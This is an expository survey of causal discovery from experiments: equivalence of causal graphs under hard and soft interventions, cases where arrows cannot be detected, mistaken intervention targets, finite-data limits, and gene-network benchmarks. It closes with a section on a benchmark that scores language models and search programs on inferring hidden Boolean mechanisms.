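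A researcher can't list the p-colliders without already knowing the graph, so Addanki and colleagues choose the variables to set at random, in enough different combinations that some experiment is likely to include the right ones. If no pair of variables has more than τ p-colliders, the number of experiments grows as τ log N, where N is the number of variables. The constants in the proof are large. With 1,000 variables and τ = 2, the method needs roughly 1,000 experiments or more, so it has no advantage over setting all variables but one in each of 1,000 experiments. With a million variables, it needs fewer than 3,000 experiments, but each sets about half a million variables. For some graphs, any plan fixed in advance still needs a number of experiments proportional to N.

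### Interventional equivalence with hidden common causes

The sleep example needs both hidden causes. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, consider the same two graphs without the quiet home. A hard intervention on mood then distinguishes the graphs, because without a direct arrow, nothing connects sleep to work once mood is set. A soft intervention does not distinguish them, because it leaves the arrows into mood in place, so sleep and work stay associated in both graphs, whether or not we compare people in the same mood.

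Hauser and Bühlmann's test for interventional equivalence covers only graphs without hidden common causes. Zhou and colleagues give a test for hard interventions that allows them. It takes the experiments two at a time, with passive observation again counting as an experiment:

1. Draw a copy of the graph for each of the two experiments, and erase the arrows into the variables that experiment sets.
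2. Add an extra node that stands for the switch from one experiment to the other. In both copies, draw arrows from it to the variables that only one of the experiments sets.
3. Join any two nodes that stay dependent whatever measured variables we hold fixed. If this joins the extra node to a variable in one copy, join it to the same variable in the other copy too.
4. Do the same for the second graph and compare the results. The two graphs are equivalent if, for every pair of experiments, they have the same adjacencies, the same unshielded colliders, and the same colliders on certain longer paths.

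The second half of step 3 is needed because the data can show that a variable behaves differently in the two experiments without showing which copy of the graph accounts for the difference.

Zhou and colleagues used the test to count how many graphs remain possible after a few experiments. For four measured variables there are 34,752 possibilities, since there are 543 loop-free graphs and each of the six pairs may or may not have a hidden common cause. They drew 30 graphs at random and allowed two experiments on each, either passive observation or an intervention on one variable. On average, 677 graphs remained with hard interventions and 1,219 with soft ones, though the numbers varied widely between graphs. Hard interventions had a larger advantage when there were more hidden common causes. For five variables that were all adjacent, they left about 80% as many graphs as soft interventions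 when one pair in ten had a hidden common cause, and 37% as many when nine in ten did.

*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) addresses post-treatment selection, in which subjects enter the data only if they meet some condition after the intervention. This selection creates associations that no causal arrow explains. The paper notes that earlier methods for systems with hidden variables also identify the causal graph only up to an equivalence class.

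### Three models with numbers

These results are about which variables are independent and which probabilities stay the same between experiments. Two graphs that agree on all of that could still predict effects of different sizes. Eberhardt therefore constructs three numerical models in which every variable has two values. We can tell them as versions of the sleep example. Half of all people have a quiet home and half have a good manager, independently of each other. In all three models:

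- 80% of people with a quiet home sleep well, and 20% of people with a noisy one.
- 80% of people are in a good mood if they slept well or have a good manager (or both), and 20% of everyone else.

In the *no-arrow model*, 20% of people who have a noisy home, a bad manager and a bad mood are productive, compared with 80% of everyone else. The other two models add a direct arrow from sleep to work.

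In a survey, 78.8% of good sleepers and 60.8% of bad sleepers would be productive, a gap of 18 points. If a researcher sets sleep at random, the figures become 77% and 68%, so half the gap in the survey came from the quiet home. All three models give these figures. Addanki and colleagues use such comparisons between observing a value and setting it to detect hidden common causes.

The *detectable-arrow model* differs from the no-arrow model only for people who slept badly but are in a good mood. In the no-arrow model, 80% of them are productive whatever their home and manager are like, while in the detectable-arrow model that percentage depends on both. The last four columns of the table show how these people divide among the four combinations of home and manager in each experiment.

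| Home, manager | Productive | Survey | Set sleep | Set mood | Set both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, good | 84% | 16% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Quiet, bad | 64% | 4% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Noisy, good | 79% | 64% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Noisy, bad | 84% | 16% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| **Average productive** | | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** | **77.75%** |

In the survey, for example, the average is 0.16 × 84 + 0.04 × 64 + 0.64 × 79 + 0.16 × 84, or 80%. The two models therefore match exactly in the survey and in every single-variable experiment, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. They differ when the researcher sets both sleep and mood. Among people in a good mood, 77.75% of bad sleepers are then productive, compared with 80% of good sleepers. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 5,000 people in each group.

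Assuming faithfulness doesn't help distinguish the two models, because neither violates it in any of these experiments. Eberhardt conjectures that, for any number of variables N, there are pairs of models like these that match exactly in all experiments on at most N − 2 of the variables.

The *undetectable-arrow model* differs from the no-arrow model only for people who slept well and are in a good mood:

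| | Good manager | Bad manager |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet home | 82.5% productive | 77.5% productive |
| Noisy home | 70% productive | 90% productive |

Each row averages 80%, the figure in the no-arrow model. Among people who slept well, mood doesn't depend on the manager, so half of those in a good mood have a good manager, whatever their home is like. This holds whether the researcher sets sleep, mood, both or neither. The experiments change only the proportion of quiet homes, which doesn't affect the overall average because both rows have the same average. Setting both sleep and mood, for instance, gives (82.5 + 77.5 + 70 + 90)/4, or 80%.

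The undetectable-arrow model gives the same results as the no-arrow model under every hard intervention on sleep, mood and work, alone or in combination. The arrow is detectable only when the home and the manager are also taken into account. Among people in a good mood with a noisy home and a bad manager, 90% are productive after a good night and 80% after a bad one. If researchers can carry out only hard interventions on the three measured variables, condition 2 fails, because no experiment they can run will contradict the false model.

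### How linearity helps

A stronger assumption about the mechanisms can make single-variable experiments sufficient again. Suppose sleep, mood and work are continuous and all effects are linear. One unit of sleep raises mood by a = 0.5, and one unit of mood raises work by b = 0.6. If there is also a direct arrow from sleep to work, one unit of sleep raises work by a further c = 0.2.

When the researcher sets sleep, each extra unit raises work by ab = 0.3 without the direct arrow from sleep to work, and by ab + c = 0.5 with it. These are also the correlations between sleep and work if every variable has a variance of 1 in the experiment. The same experiment gives a, the effect of sleep on mood, and a second experiment that sets mood gives b, the effect of mood on work. The researcher can then subtract ab from the measured effect of sleep on work to get the direct effect, c.

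This works because in a linear model the hidden causes add to or subtract from work without changing how strongly work responds to mood. Eberhardt cites a 2010 proof by Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines that single-variable experiments are enough to identify any linear model with hidden common causes, even if it has loops and violates faithfulness. If c were −0.3, for example, sleep would have no overall effect on work, but the calculation would still give the direct effect: 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Similar results hold for some "noisy-or" models, in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of switching the effect on. Eberhardt leaves open what the weakest sufficient assumption is.

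If effects aren't linear, the same calculation can point to an arrow that doesn't exist. In the no-arrow model, setting sleep raises the share of people in a good mood by 30 points, and setting mood raises the share who are productive by 15. The product is 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 points, but the actual effect of sleep on work is 9 points. Someone who assumed linearity would attribute the other 4.5 points to a direct effect. The data would at least show that this assumption is wrong, because setting mood raises the share who are productive by 24 points among bad sleepers and 6 among good sleepers, whereas in a linear model the increase would be the same in both groups.

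### Woodward's definition of a direct cause

The undetectable arrow is also a problem for the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines X as a direct cause of Z, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Z or its probabilities while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed at some values. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* illustrates "at some values" with a car. Petrol in the tank makes no difference to whether the engine starts when the battery is dead, but it does when the battery is charged, and that one case is enough to make petrol a direct cause.

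By this test, sleep in the undetectable-arrow model is not a direct cause of work relative to the set of sleep, mood and work. Changing people's sleep does not change the share who are productive, whichever mood the researcher imposes. Sleep is a direct cause of work relative to a larger set that also includes the home and the manager, because it does make a difference among people with a noisy home and a bad manager.

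There is no contradiction, because the definition makes directness relative to the chosen variables, as Eberhardt accepts. Normally, adding a variable turns a direct cause into an indirect one, as when we add the sensor between the two lights. Here, the added variables don't lie between sleep and work, and adding them oddly creates a direct cause where there was none. Two scientists could therefore both be correct when one reports that sleep has no effect on work once mood is set and the other, having measured and set more variables, reports a direct effect.

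A defender of Woodward can also argue that there seems little point in drawing the arrow if it makes no difference to any experiment on the measured variables, since someone who will only ever act on those variables loses nothing by leaving it out. Eberhardt answers that a soft intervention can reveal the arrow, using another pair of models with the same two graphs but different numbers. In the sleep example, this intervention would raise the chance of a good mood from 80% to 85% for people who slept well and have a good manager. Mood then carries some information about the manager among good sleepers, so the positive and negative direct effects no longer balance. The share of people who slept well, are in a good mood and are productive becomes 24.928% without the arrow and 24.856% with it.

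The difference is tiny, but a careful experimenter could detect it. Since Woodward's definition counts only hard interventions, the experimenter could then demonstrate an effect that supposedly doesn't exist. Widening the definition to include soft interventions on other variables would fix this, but soft interventions can be harder to carry out. A researcher can set mood without knowing what normally affects it, but changing mood only for people with a good manager is much harder when nobody has measured who has one.

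Another response is to blame the hidden common causes and restrict the definition to sets of variables without any. Eberhardt points out that this would exclude much of science. It also seems to miss the problem, because once the researcher has set both sleep and mood, the home and the manager affect only work and are no longer common causes of anything measured. Restricting the definition to linear models would work, as would assuming faithfulness in experiments as well as in observation. But defining causes by interventions was appealing partly because it seemed not to need such assumptions. Eberhardt's examples undermine the idea that experiments can replace assumptions about the system, though they leave the definition consistent.

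### Whether such cases are rare

Undetectable arrows may be too unusual to worry about. Eberhardt shows that an extra arrow can escape detection under every hard intervention on the measured variables only if the model's probabilities satisfy certain exact equations. Like models whose linear effects cancel exactly, such models have measure zero among all models with the arrow.

This argument is about how many of the models with the arrow hide it. But a researcher whose data fit the no-arrow model needs to know whether some model with the arrow would fit equally well. Eberhardt shows that such a model is easy to construct whenever, for instance, the manager makes no difference to the mood of people who slept well. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since it will be true if either a good night's sleep or a good manager is enough to put people in as good a mood as they are likely to be in. With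 finite data, it only has to be approximately true.

The detectable-arrow model doesn't even need this condition. Its four figures for productivity have to give the right average in the survey, when the researcher sets sleep, and when the researcher sets mood. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so a rival of this kind always exists unless some of the probabilities are 0 or 1. The researcher can get the fourth equation by setting both sleep and mood at once.

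Adding another hidden factor can hide an arrow almost anywhere. In Eberhardt's simplest example, a cause S and a hidden fair coin W both affect R. R is on with probability 0.8 if exactly one of S and W is on, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Changing S changes the probability of R by 0.6, but the direction depends on W. Because the coin is fair, the two effects cancel, and R is on half the time whatever S is. A similar coin could be added to the no-arrow model, so that sleep helps half of all people and harms the other half by the same amount. The same method works for any model in which the effect depends partly on chance. Without faithfulness or a similar assumption, hard interventions on the measured variables can therefore never rule out a direct arrow in such a model.

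The hidden effects don't have to be small either. Eberhardt gives a version with deterministic mechanisms, in which the direct arrow switches the outcome from 0 to 1 for one combination of the hidden causes and from 1 to 0 for another. The rarity of such models may still be a good reason to bet against an undetectable arrow, but that bet depends on a prior judgment about which models are likely, and the experiments provide no evidence for that judgment.

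### Variables measured in separate studies

A variable may be missing from one study because researchers measured it in another. In *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2013) examines what researchers lose when they combine observational studies that each measure only some of the variables. The results assume the Markov condition and faithfulness but don't depend on hidden common causes of the full set of variables.

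In Mayo-Wilson's example, intelligence improves both grades and test scores, and both improve the chance of admission to college. Intelligence may also affect admission directly. If it does not, intelligence and admission are independent among applicants with the same grades and test scores. Checking this requires all four measurements for each applicant. A study without test scores will find an association among applicants with equal grades even if there is no direct effect, because intelligence still affects admission through test scores. A study without grades has the same problem, because intelligence also affects admission through grades. Four studies that cover every set of three variables therefore cannot settle whether there is a direct effect, however large they are. Mayo-Wilson reports that the same difficulty arises in real data on ventilators and blood oxygen in intensive care.

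How much is lost depends on how many variables researchers can measure together:

- If they can measure every set that leaves out just one variable, two graphs that fit all the studies can differ by at most two adjacencies, one in each graph that the other lacks.
- If they can measure at most k of n variables together, one graph can have (n − k + 1)(n − k)/2 adjacencies that the other lacks. With ten variables measured five at a time, that is 15 out of a possible 45.
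- If the true graph has fewer than 2k − 2 arrows, they lose nothing. For studies of three variables this means fewer than four arrows, and the admissions graph has exactly four.

For larger systems, Mayo-Wilson proves that if k stays fixed while the number of variables grows, the share of graphs for which something is lost approaches 100%. This result again treats all graphs as equally likely, so it mostly describes dense ones. Loss is less common among sparse graphs. A lemma in the proofs shows that a rival can add a link between two variables only if at least one of them has k − 1 or more parents in the true graph. If no variable has more than four parents, studies of ten variables at a time would rule out every false extra link. But researchers would have to study every possible set of ten, and 1,000 variables have about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets.

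Mayo-Wilson expects a similar problem for experiments when cost or ethics rules out some interventions, but leaves open how extensive it would be. The admissions example suggests why. Randomly assigning grades would close one path from intelligence to admission, and randomly assigning test scores would close the other. If these were done in separate experiments, and neither recorded the variable assigned in the other, each experiment would still leave one path open.

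## Imprecise interventions and finite data

The results so far depend on condition 4, which requires that every intervention changes its intended target and nothing else, and that the experimenter has enough data to detect each effect. If either requirement is not met, an experiment can fail to rule out a false model and can also produce evidence against the true one.

### Soft interventions

In the sleep survey, a researcher found the right graph by setting everyone's mood to 2. This may be impossible in practice. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that nobody can make a mental state independent of its other causes. A gift, for example, is a soft intervention on mood. It will cheer people up, but those who slept well will still tend to be more cheerful than those who slept badly.

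Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a gift, and the gift raises mood (Y) by one unit. With the coefficients used before, the three graphs imply these differences between people with and without a gift:

| Graph | Sleep | Work | Sleep, among people in the same mood | Work, among people in the same mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
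| X ← Y → Z | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first graph, people who got a gift slept worse than others in the same mood, because part of their good mood came from the gift. Every row is different, so we can identify the graph by giving gifts as well as we could by setting mood.

Soft interventions can even be more efficient than hard ones. Because they leave every arrow in place, a researcher can push many variables at once without the pushes interfering with each other. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment can identify any graph without hidden common causes if the researcher pushes all the variables but one, each by its own coin toss. With hard interventions, 1,000 variables could take ten experiments. If the researcher can act on only one variable per experiment, both kinds of intervention need N − 1 experiments for N variables in the worst case.

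But the single experiment needs more data because it relies on more independence tests, and those tests hold more variables fixed. Zhou and colleagues found that soft interventions also protect less against hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines give two graphs on three variables, with a hidden common cause for every pair, that no soft interventions on the three variables can distinguish.

Even with only two variables, a random push may fail to reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose the gift raises mood but people with a gift sleep no better than anyone else. Sleep might affect mood, or a quiet home might affect both. In either case, people with a gift will have slept worse than others in the same mood, so that comparison can't tell the two explanations apart. The researcher also has to push sleep at random and see whether mood changes. Economists use outside sources of variation,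 called "instrumental variables", in a similar way, but they usually know which variable comes first and only want to know whether it affects the other.

### How a mistaken target removes the true model

A researcher may mistake a soft intervention for a hard one. If X → Y → Z is true, a hard intervention on mood would remove its correlation with sleep. The gift is a soft intervention, and the correlation afterward is still 0.72. A researcher who thinks the gift fixed people's moods and checks only this correlation will reject the true graph and keep the two in which mood affects sleep. Checking the averages would reveal the mistake, because the gift didn't change how well anyone slept.

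An unnoticed extra target can cause worse errors. Suppose light X controls light Y through a sensor. Someone switches Y off, accidentally brushes the switch for X, and sees both lights go off. If they record this as "I switched Y and X followed", they have to reject both "X causes Y" and the hidden timer, since each implies that X would stay as it was. That leaves only "Y causes X". They then switch X without touching Y's switch, and Y follows, which rules out "Y causes X" as well. The obvious explanation for the whole record is two sensors, one facing each light, but this model is false even though it fits everything they wrote down.

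Repeating an experiment will reveal a one-time error in an intervention, but if every attempt to change one variable also changes another, repetition will only make the false result look better supported.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, construct a case in which the errors exactly reverse an arrow. We can tell it with two lights again. X is on half the time, and Y is on 60% of the time when X is on and 40% of the time when X is off. The true model is that X affects Y. Because the percentages are symmetrical, a model in which Y affects X fits the observations equally well. Now suppose that every attempt to switch one light also disturbs the other:

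| Attempt | Other light, if the action had no side effects | Other light, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Switch X on | Y on 60% of the time | Y on 50% |
| Switch X off | Y on 40% | Y on 50% |
| Switch Y on | X on 50% | X on 60% |
| Switch Y off | X on 50% | X on 40% |

The last column is exactly what the reversed model predicts. An experimenter who assumes that each action has only its intended effect will reject the true model and accept the reversed one, and no amount of data will correct this. Jørgensen and colleagues admit that they tuned the side effects to produce this result. They mention earlier suggestions that nature doesn't contain such coincidences, but the brushed switch example needed no tuning.

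A more cautious experimenter can treat the targets as unknown. Each candidate is then a causal model plus a guess about what each action touched. When both lights go off, "X causes Y" is still possible if the action touched X, "Y causes X" if it touched Y, and the timer if it touched both. The experimenter won't reject the true model, but can't rule out the others without some assumption about the targets. For example, if every action touches exactly one light, then both lights going off rules out the timer, and only one light going off shows that that light doesn't control the other.

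### Raising total cholesterol

Sometimes the variable itself is the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues work through an example from Spirtes and Scheines about whether total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, causes heart disease. In their version, one unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, one unit of HDL lowers it by 1, and the two vary independently and by the same amount.

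In the population, people with one more unit of total cholesterol have on average half a unit more of each kind. Their score is therefore higher by 2 × ½ − ½, or ½. A researcher who measures only the total will predict that raising it by one unit raises the score by ½. What actually happens depends on how somebody raises it:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in heart disease score |
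|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| +½ | +½ | +1 | +½ |
| +⅓ | +⅔ | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

"Raise total cholesterol by one unit" is therefore not a single intervention and has no single effect. Two laboratories using different drugs could report opposite effects, and each could claim to have refuted the other's model. Larger samples would only make both laboratories more confident. An experimenter can see the prediction fail without knowing about LDL and HDL, but needs that knowledge to understand why it failed.

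### Deciding whether an action was an intervention

Someone could defend the cholesterol model by saying that a drug that raises only LDL doesn't count as an intervention on total cholesterol, because it also changes how heart disease depends on the total. By this rule, only drugs that raise both kinds of cholesterol equally count, and the model predicts their effects correctly.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the observations if an action counts as an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the intended probabilities, leaves every other variable depending on its parents as the model describes, and creates no new dependencies. The model's prediction for an intervention is the product of these probabilities, so any action that meets the conditions must have the predicted outcome, and an action with any other outcome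 doesn't count as the intervention.

The usual definition of an intervention, which requires every other mechanism to stay the same, makes this circular reading easy. If light X turns off when somebody switches light Y, a defender of "X causes Y" can always answer, "You must have touched X." The defender was right in the case where the hand brushed the switch, but the lights would look the same if Y controlled X.

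One might hope for a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties that such a rule should have:

- If an action's outcome matches what the model predicts for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted outcomes.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
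- An action that creates a dependence that the graph excludes doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that only the circular rule has all four, so we must give one up if we want experiments to be able to refute models. For example, we could insist on explaining every action as a hard intervention, or as an intervention on a single variable. The cholesterol model then fails, as it should. But the more actions we consider, the more likely it is that one of them will also refute a sensible model.

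Another proposal is to count only the simplest way of doing something. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the smokers take up exercise to compensate. Under this proposal, the study doesn't show the effect of smoking, because smoking without the exercise would have been simpler. However, which way is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. In another example, a person can go to one of three places on the left or three on the right. Going left brings a reward two times in three if the simplest way to do it is to pick one of the three places at random, but never if the simplest way is to walk to the nearest.

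In practice, experimenters avoid this circularity because they have other evidence about what their actions do. An electrician can trace the wires, and a biologist can measure whether the disabled gene became less active. This evidence depends on causal knowledge they already had, about wires or cell chemistry. The circularity proof shows that nobody can check the first half of condition 4 from the outcomes alone, but because other evidence is available, it is not a reason to distrust experiments.

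### What limited data leave standing

With limited data, a separating intervention rules out a false model only if the results differ from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain, whereas unlimited data would reveal any difference, however small.

Suppose an experiment compares two groups of equal size, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 16/d² people. Better sleep raised work by 0.4, which takes about 100 people per group to detect. An effect a tenth as large takes about 10,000 per group. In a smaller study, the data usually won't rule out a model that omits this smaller effect.

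Strong effects can also be hard to detect if they nearly cancel. Suppose exercise lowers weight by 0.30 directly and raises it by 0.28 by making people eat more. The overall effect is only −0.02, and a trial of exercise would need about 40,000 people per group to detect it. A trial that also controlled what people ate would need about 180 per group to detect the direct effect. Exact cancellation has probability zero if we pick coefficients at random, but if the direct and indirect effects are each equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, they cancel to within 0.05 about 5% of the time.

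The third difficulty is the number of comparisons. Suppose the true graph implies 20 independences, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance that the true graph passes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A researcher who drops every graph that fails a test will drop the true one almost two times in three. Dividing the threshold by 20 solves this, but detecting the same effects then takes nearly twice as many people.

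Genetics experiments can involve many more comparisons. If biologists disable 622 genes in turn and check each one's effect on the other 621, they make about 386,000 comparisons. At the 5% threshold, they would find about 19,000 apparent effects even if no gene affected any other. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons would require measuring almost five times as many cells. Many biologists instead accept that a fixed share of their findings, such as one in ten, will be false. That is reasonable for a list of leads, but a false finding can do more harm in a causal graph, where one wrong arrow can cause Meek's rules to reverse others.

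### Signalling proteins in immune cells

Real data combine all of these problems. The data set from *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (Sachs et al., 2005) has become a standard test for causal discovery. It covers 11 proteins and lipids measured in thousands of individual human immune cells, some of them treated with chemicals that act on particular molecules. The team's program recovered most of the relationships that biologists had already reported. It also predicted new ones, which the team confirmed by experiment.

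Nobody knows the true graph, so researchers compare each result with a consensus network drawn from earlier biology. The published graph lacked three arrows that Sachs and colleagues had expected to find (*Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, 2024). Later studies differ on whether to add these arrows to the reference graph. *Causal Preference Elicitation* uses 17 arrows, while *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses 20. The consensus network also seems to contain a loop. Most programs cannot represent loops, so researchers usually leave the loop out of the reference graph.

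The usual score is the number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the program's graph into the reference graph. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an empty graph scores 17 against the 17-arrow reference. Each correct arrow lowers the score by one, and each arrow between two variables that are unconnected in the reference raises it by one. A program that outputs five correct arrows and five of these false ones therefore also scores 17, the same as a program that outputs none.

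The effects of the interventions are also in doubt. According to *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021), one kind of intervention in this study changed the activity of the target proteins, not their amount. Suppose that A affects B, B affects C, and a chemical stops B from acting on C. The measured level of B will still follow A, but C will no longer respond to B. A hard intervention on B would do the opposite, so that B stopped following A but C kept following B. A program that treats the chemical as a hard intervention may well conclude that B has no effect on C, and so remove a true arrow.

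The same reanalysis let several programs choose among the five available interventions. Each program's graph was closer to the reference after all five interventions than before, but none did particularly well. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) found an error in the published data: for two of the proteins, the first 848 measurements under one chemical are identical to those under another. The paper's graph resembled the consensus less than the original graph did.

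Researchers still use the data. *PACER* (2026), a program for large sets of interventions, recovered many of the accepted relationships from 5,846 measurements under six conditions. Such agreement is some evidence that a program works, but the data cover only 11 variables with one reference graph, and researchers have had two decades to find settings that give the expected answer. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the program, the consensus or the record of the interventions could be wrong.

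### Disabling hundreds of genes

Newer experiments are far larger. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) presents a test built from two data sets in which biologists had used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene per cell. Each data set contains about 163,000 cells. One targets 622 genes in leukaemia cells, and the other targets 383 in retinal cells.

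Chevalley and colleagues kept a target gene only if the intervention had cut its activity by at least 30%, where they could measure this, and had detectably changed the activity of at least 50 genes. They also removed cells in which the target was still too active. These filters deal with the worst failures of condition 4, although a 30% cut is still a soft intervention, or at best an incomplete one. Requiring 50 detectable changes also favours genes with strong effects, which should make the test easier.

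Since the true network is unknown, they scored the programs in two ways. One was to compare the results with databases of known interactions, which are incomplete and cover well-studied genes best. The other used cells that the programs had not seen, and had two parts:

- For every arrow from A to B in a program's graph, they measured how far disabling A shifted the distribution of B's activity, and averaged these distances. A higher average is better.
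- For random pairs with no path from A to B in the graph, they tested whether disabling A changed B anyway. The share of pairs with a detectable change is the *false omission rate*, and lower is better. Even a perfect graph would score about 5%, because the test gives that many false alarms.

Neither part distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects B and B affects C, a graph gets credit for an extra arrow from A to C.

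Programs that use the interventions did not perform best, although in theory they should have. GIES, Hauser and Bühlmann's program for interventional data, did no better than GES, the version that uses only undisturbed cells. In the overall ranking of 12 programs, GES came fifth and GIES seventh on the leukaemia data, and they took the last two places on the retina data. GRNBoost, which has no causal theory behind it and only looks for genes that help to predict other genes, came first on the leukaemia data. Giving GIES more interventions on the retina data made its results worse.

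Chevalley and colleagues blame the programs more than the data. Most of the programs couldn't handle hundreds of genes at once, so the researchers divided the genes into groups and ran the programs on each group separately. A gene in one group that regulates two genes in another then becomes a hidden common cause. Many programs also assume there are no feedback loops or that effects are linear, and real cells violate both assumptions. This explanation is plausible, and it means the result doesn't contradict the theorems about interventions, because conditions 1 and 5 failed along with condition 4.

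Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) report in *The CausalBench challenge* that the winning programs in a contest held soon afterwards clearly beat the earlier ones, and that this time the interventions helped. One of the best programs, BetterBoost, ranks each possible arrow from A to B mainly by the evidence that disabling A changes B. Where nobody has disabled A, it relies on GRNBoost's predictions.

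This is progress, but the scoring favours such programs. The test cells come from the same interventions as the training cells, and the score measures how much disabling A changes B. A program can do well by listing the largest changes in the training data, without working out which are direct. The contest therefore shows that data from interventions help to predict the effects of the same interventions in new cells, which is a much weaker result than finding the causal graph.

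Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, separated the two questions by also using simulated cells, for which they knew the true graph. They scored each program from 0 to 1 on how many of its arrows were right and how many true arrows it found, with more weight on the first. These are the results for ten genes without measurement noise:

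| Program | Uses the interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated systems | Yes | 0.92 |
| DCDI, which fits a causal graph with neural networks | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference, which lists the largest changes | Yes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | No | 0.53 |

As the theory predicts, every program that used the interventions beat GRNBoost2, which didn't use them and often drew arrows backwards. But AVICI and DCDI needed thousands of cells to perform this well, and the score for GIES fell to 0.30 with 40 genes. When Sprengel and Velten added realistic measurement noise to the 40-gene data, Mean Difference did best, even though it doesn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

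They then used real data on 221 disabled genes in melanoma cells. There were 160 cells per gene on average, but only three for some. When compared against a large control group at the 5% threshold, 160 cells are enough to detect a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, while three cells are enough only if the shift is about 1.6 or larger. Mean Difference generally scored highest again. The programs also disagreed. On all 221 genes, no two of their graphs shared more than 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either. Most of the arrows are probably wrong, though each program may have found a different small part of the network.

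Some researchers hope to fill the gaps with predicted experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) used a neural network to predict the effects of disabling genes that nobody had disabled, and added the predictions to real data. The best programs from the contest then had a lower false omission rate. That rate measures missed effects, not false arrows, so a program can lower it by drawing more arrows. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (Alwani and Wang, 2026) tested four other prediction models with four causal discovery programs, and found that the predicted effects were too large and made the recovered networks worse. Better prediction models may correct the sizes, but a prediction is still inferred from earlier data, so it can't rule out a causal model that fits those data.

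## Language models inferring mechanisms from interventions

Nobody knows the true gene network of a melanoma cell, so biologists can't count the false models that their experiments have failed to rule out. Researchers who test language models can avoid this problem by inventing the system. They then know every mechanism, can add any experiment, and can compare each answer with the truth.

These tests also show that an experiment can rule out a false model without removing it from a reasoner's answers. The model is ruled out if the outcome contradicts it, but the reasoner stops using it only if they notice the contradiction and find something better, as condition 5 requires.

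### How ReplaySCM works

Each problem in ReplaySCM is a hidden system of six to ten binary variables. Three have no parents, and each of the others follows a rule built from "and", "or", "not", "xor" and "iff". The system has no noise and no hidden common causes. Batzoglou's generator numbers the variables at random, so their names don't reveal their causal order, and it rejects any rule in which one of the parents makes no difference.

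The language model receives 8 to 11 tables, each from a different experiment. A table has 10 to 12 rows, and each row gives the value of every variable in one run of the system. Some tables come from the undisturbed system. In the others, the experimenter usually sets one to three variables, to the same value in every row or to values that change from row to row.

The model has to write a rule for every variable that has parents, and a program then checks the rules. For each row of the training tables, the program copies the values of the variables that have no parents and those that the experimenter set, uses the rules to compute the others, and compares the results with the table. It does the same for eight tables from experiments the model hasn't seen. An answer *fits* if it reproduces every value in the training tables, and it passes the whole test if it also reproduces every value in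 the eight unseen tables.

Condition 2 holds for these systems. If a submitted rule differs from the true one for some combination of inputs, an experiment that sets the inputs to that combination will show the difference.

To rule out easy mistakes in advance, the generator also lists short formulas that fit the tables but differ from the true rule, simulates 170 to 340 possible experiments, and adds the ones that eliminate the most formulas. It keeps a problem only if these experiments eliminate a minimum share of the formulas, which ranges from 75% to 95% depending on the type of problem. It then searches for longer wrong formulas, one variable at a time, and adds up to three more experiments to rule them out.

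### Scores in early 2026

Batzoglou told the model the causal order of the variables in 250 problems, and only which variables have no parents in another 250. The table gives the results for three language models and two search programs. One program tries formulas directly. The other estimates each variable's parents with a standard causal discovery package, then searches for a formula that uses them.

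| | Order shown: fits | Order shown: passes | Order hidden: fits | Order hidden: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| Direct search | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Parents first | 99.6% | 60% | 99.6% | 62% |

Many answers that fit were still wrong. Of the GPT-5.4 answers that fit, 44% failed at least one new experiment when the order was shown, and 54% did when it was hidden.

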